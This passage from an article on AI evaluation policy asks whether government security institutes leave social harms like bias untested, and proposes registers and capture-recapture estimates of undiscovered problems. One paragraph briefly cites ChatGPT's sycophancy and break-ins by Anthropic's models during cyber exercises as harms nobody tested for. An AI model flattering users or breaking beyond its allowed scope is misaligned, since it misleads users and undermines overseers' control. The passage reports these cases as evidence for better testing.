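### Whether security tests are enough

British ministers said that other public bodies deal with social harms. They and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that its main concern had always been security. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the change could leave unaddressed a range of harms that the government had promised to tackle through its own institute. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, also objected.

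The institutes have reasonable grounds for their choice of work. Testing whether a model can help build a chemical weapon requires secret information and specialists whom few organisations outside government can employ, while a university can test a chatbot for bias with far fewer resources. Official security tests have also produced useful results. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, cites the British institute's finding that the best models with published weights are now four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Defenders can use that gap to estimate roughly how long they have before anyone can download a model with similar abilities to today's leading closed ones.

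This shows that security tests are worth doing, but it doesn't show that they are enough. Neither does Scale AI's argument for putting fraud and data theft ahead of abstract biases. A government that leaves bias out of its security institute's work has to show that someone else is testing for it.

If security was always the institute's focus, as one British defence holds, the new name took little away, but the institute also did little to test for social harms. The defence then depends on other public bodies. Britain's data protection and equality regulators can investigate organisations that use AI unlawfully, but acting on a complaint is different from testing a system before it hurts anyone. Australia's tribunal could hear appeals against Robodebt's demands, but it did not stop the scheme.

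In the United States, other parts of NIST still work on the effects of AI on its users. They published guidance on evaluating AI in context in August and September 2026, after the government narrowed the centre's remit. The guidance helps organisations that want to run such tests, but it doesn't require anyone to run them.

### How to tell whether harms are going untested

A government could settle part of this argument by publishing a register that names, for each kind of harm, the responsible body, the systems it has tested and the date of each test. The register would help check ministers' claim that others are dealing with social harms, because a missing entry for, say, bias in chatbots that advise on welfare benefits would be easy to see. An agency could list a secret test without revealing the results.

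Researchers could also collect a year of complaints, court cases and incident reports about a product, then check whether anyone had tested for each problem before release. ChatGPT's sycophancy and the break-ins by Anthropic's models during cyber exercises would both count as untested harms. The break-ins are a security problem, which shows that security testers can miss harms in their own field too.

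Such a study would be better evidence than a count of tests on each topic, like the one in the 2023 review by Weidinger and colleagues, because a few good studies might have covered the most important risks.

Another method is to have two teams test the same system separately and compare what they find. Suppose a company's red team finds 60 kinds of problem in a chatbot, a team of outsiders finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The outsiders found a third of the company's 60. If they also found a third of the problems the company missed, their 50 are a third of the total, which would be 150. The two teams have found 90 between them, so about 60 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of them turn up in a later catch.

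The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all the problems are equally easy to find. If both teams used the same list of harms, they might have 40 problems in common instead of 20. The estimated total would then be only 75, of which the teams would have found 70, so the testing would look almost complete even if the list had left out a whole class of harm. The outsiders should therefore draw up their own list, preferably with people who will be affected by the system's decisions.

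Some harms will be missing from complaints and from both teams' lists because the victims don't know about them. A woman unfairly rejected by a hiring tool sees only a rejection letter and can't compare her score with a man's. Somebody has to look for such cases deliberately, for example by sending employers matched pairs of applications. If these audits kept finding discrimination in products that had passed developers' and governments' tests, that would be strong evidence that the tests were leaving out a serious harm.
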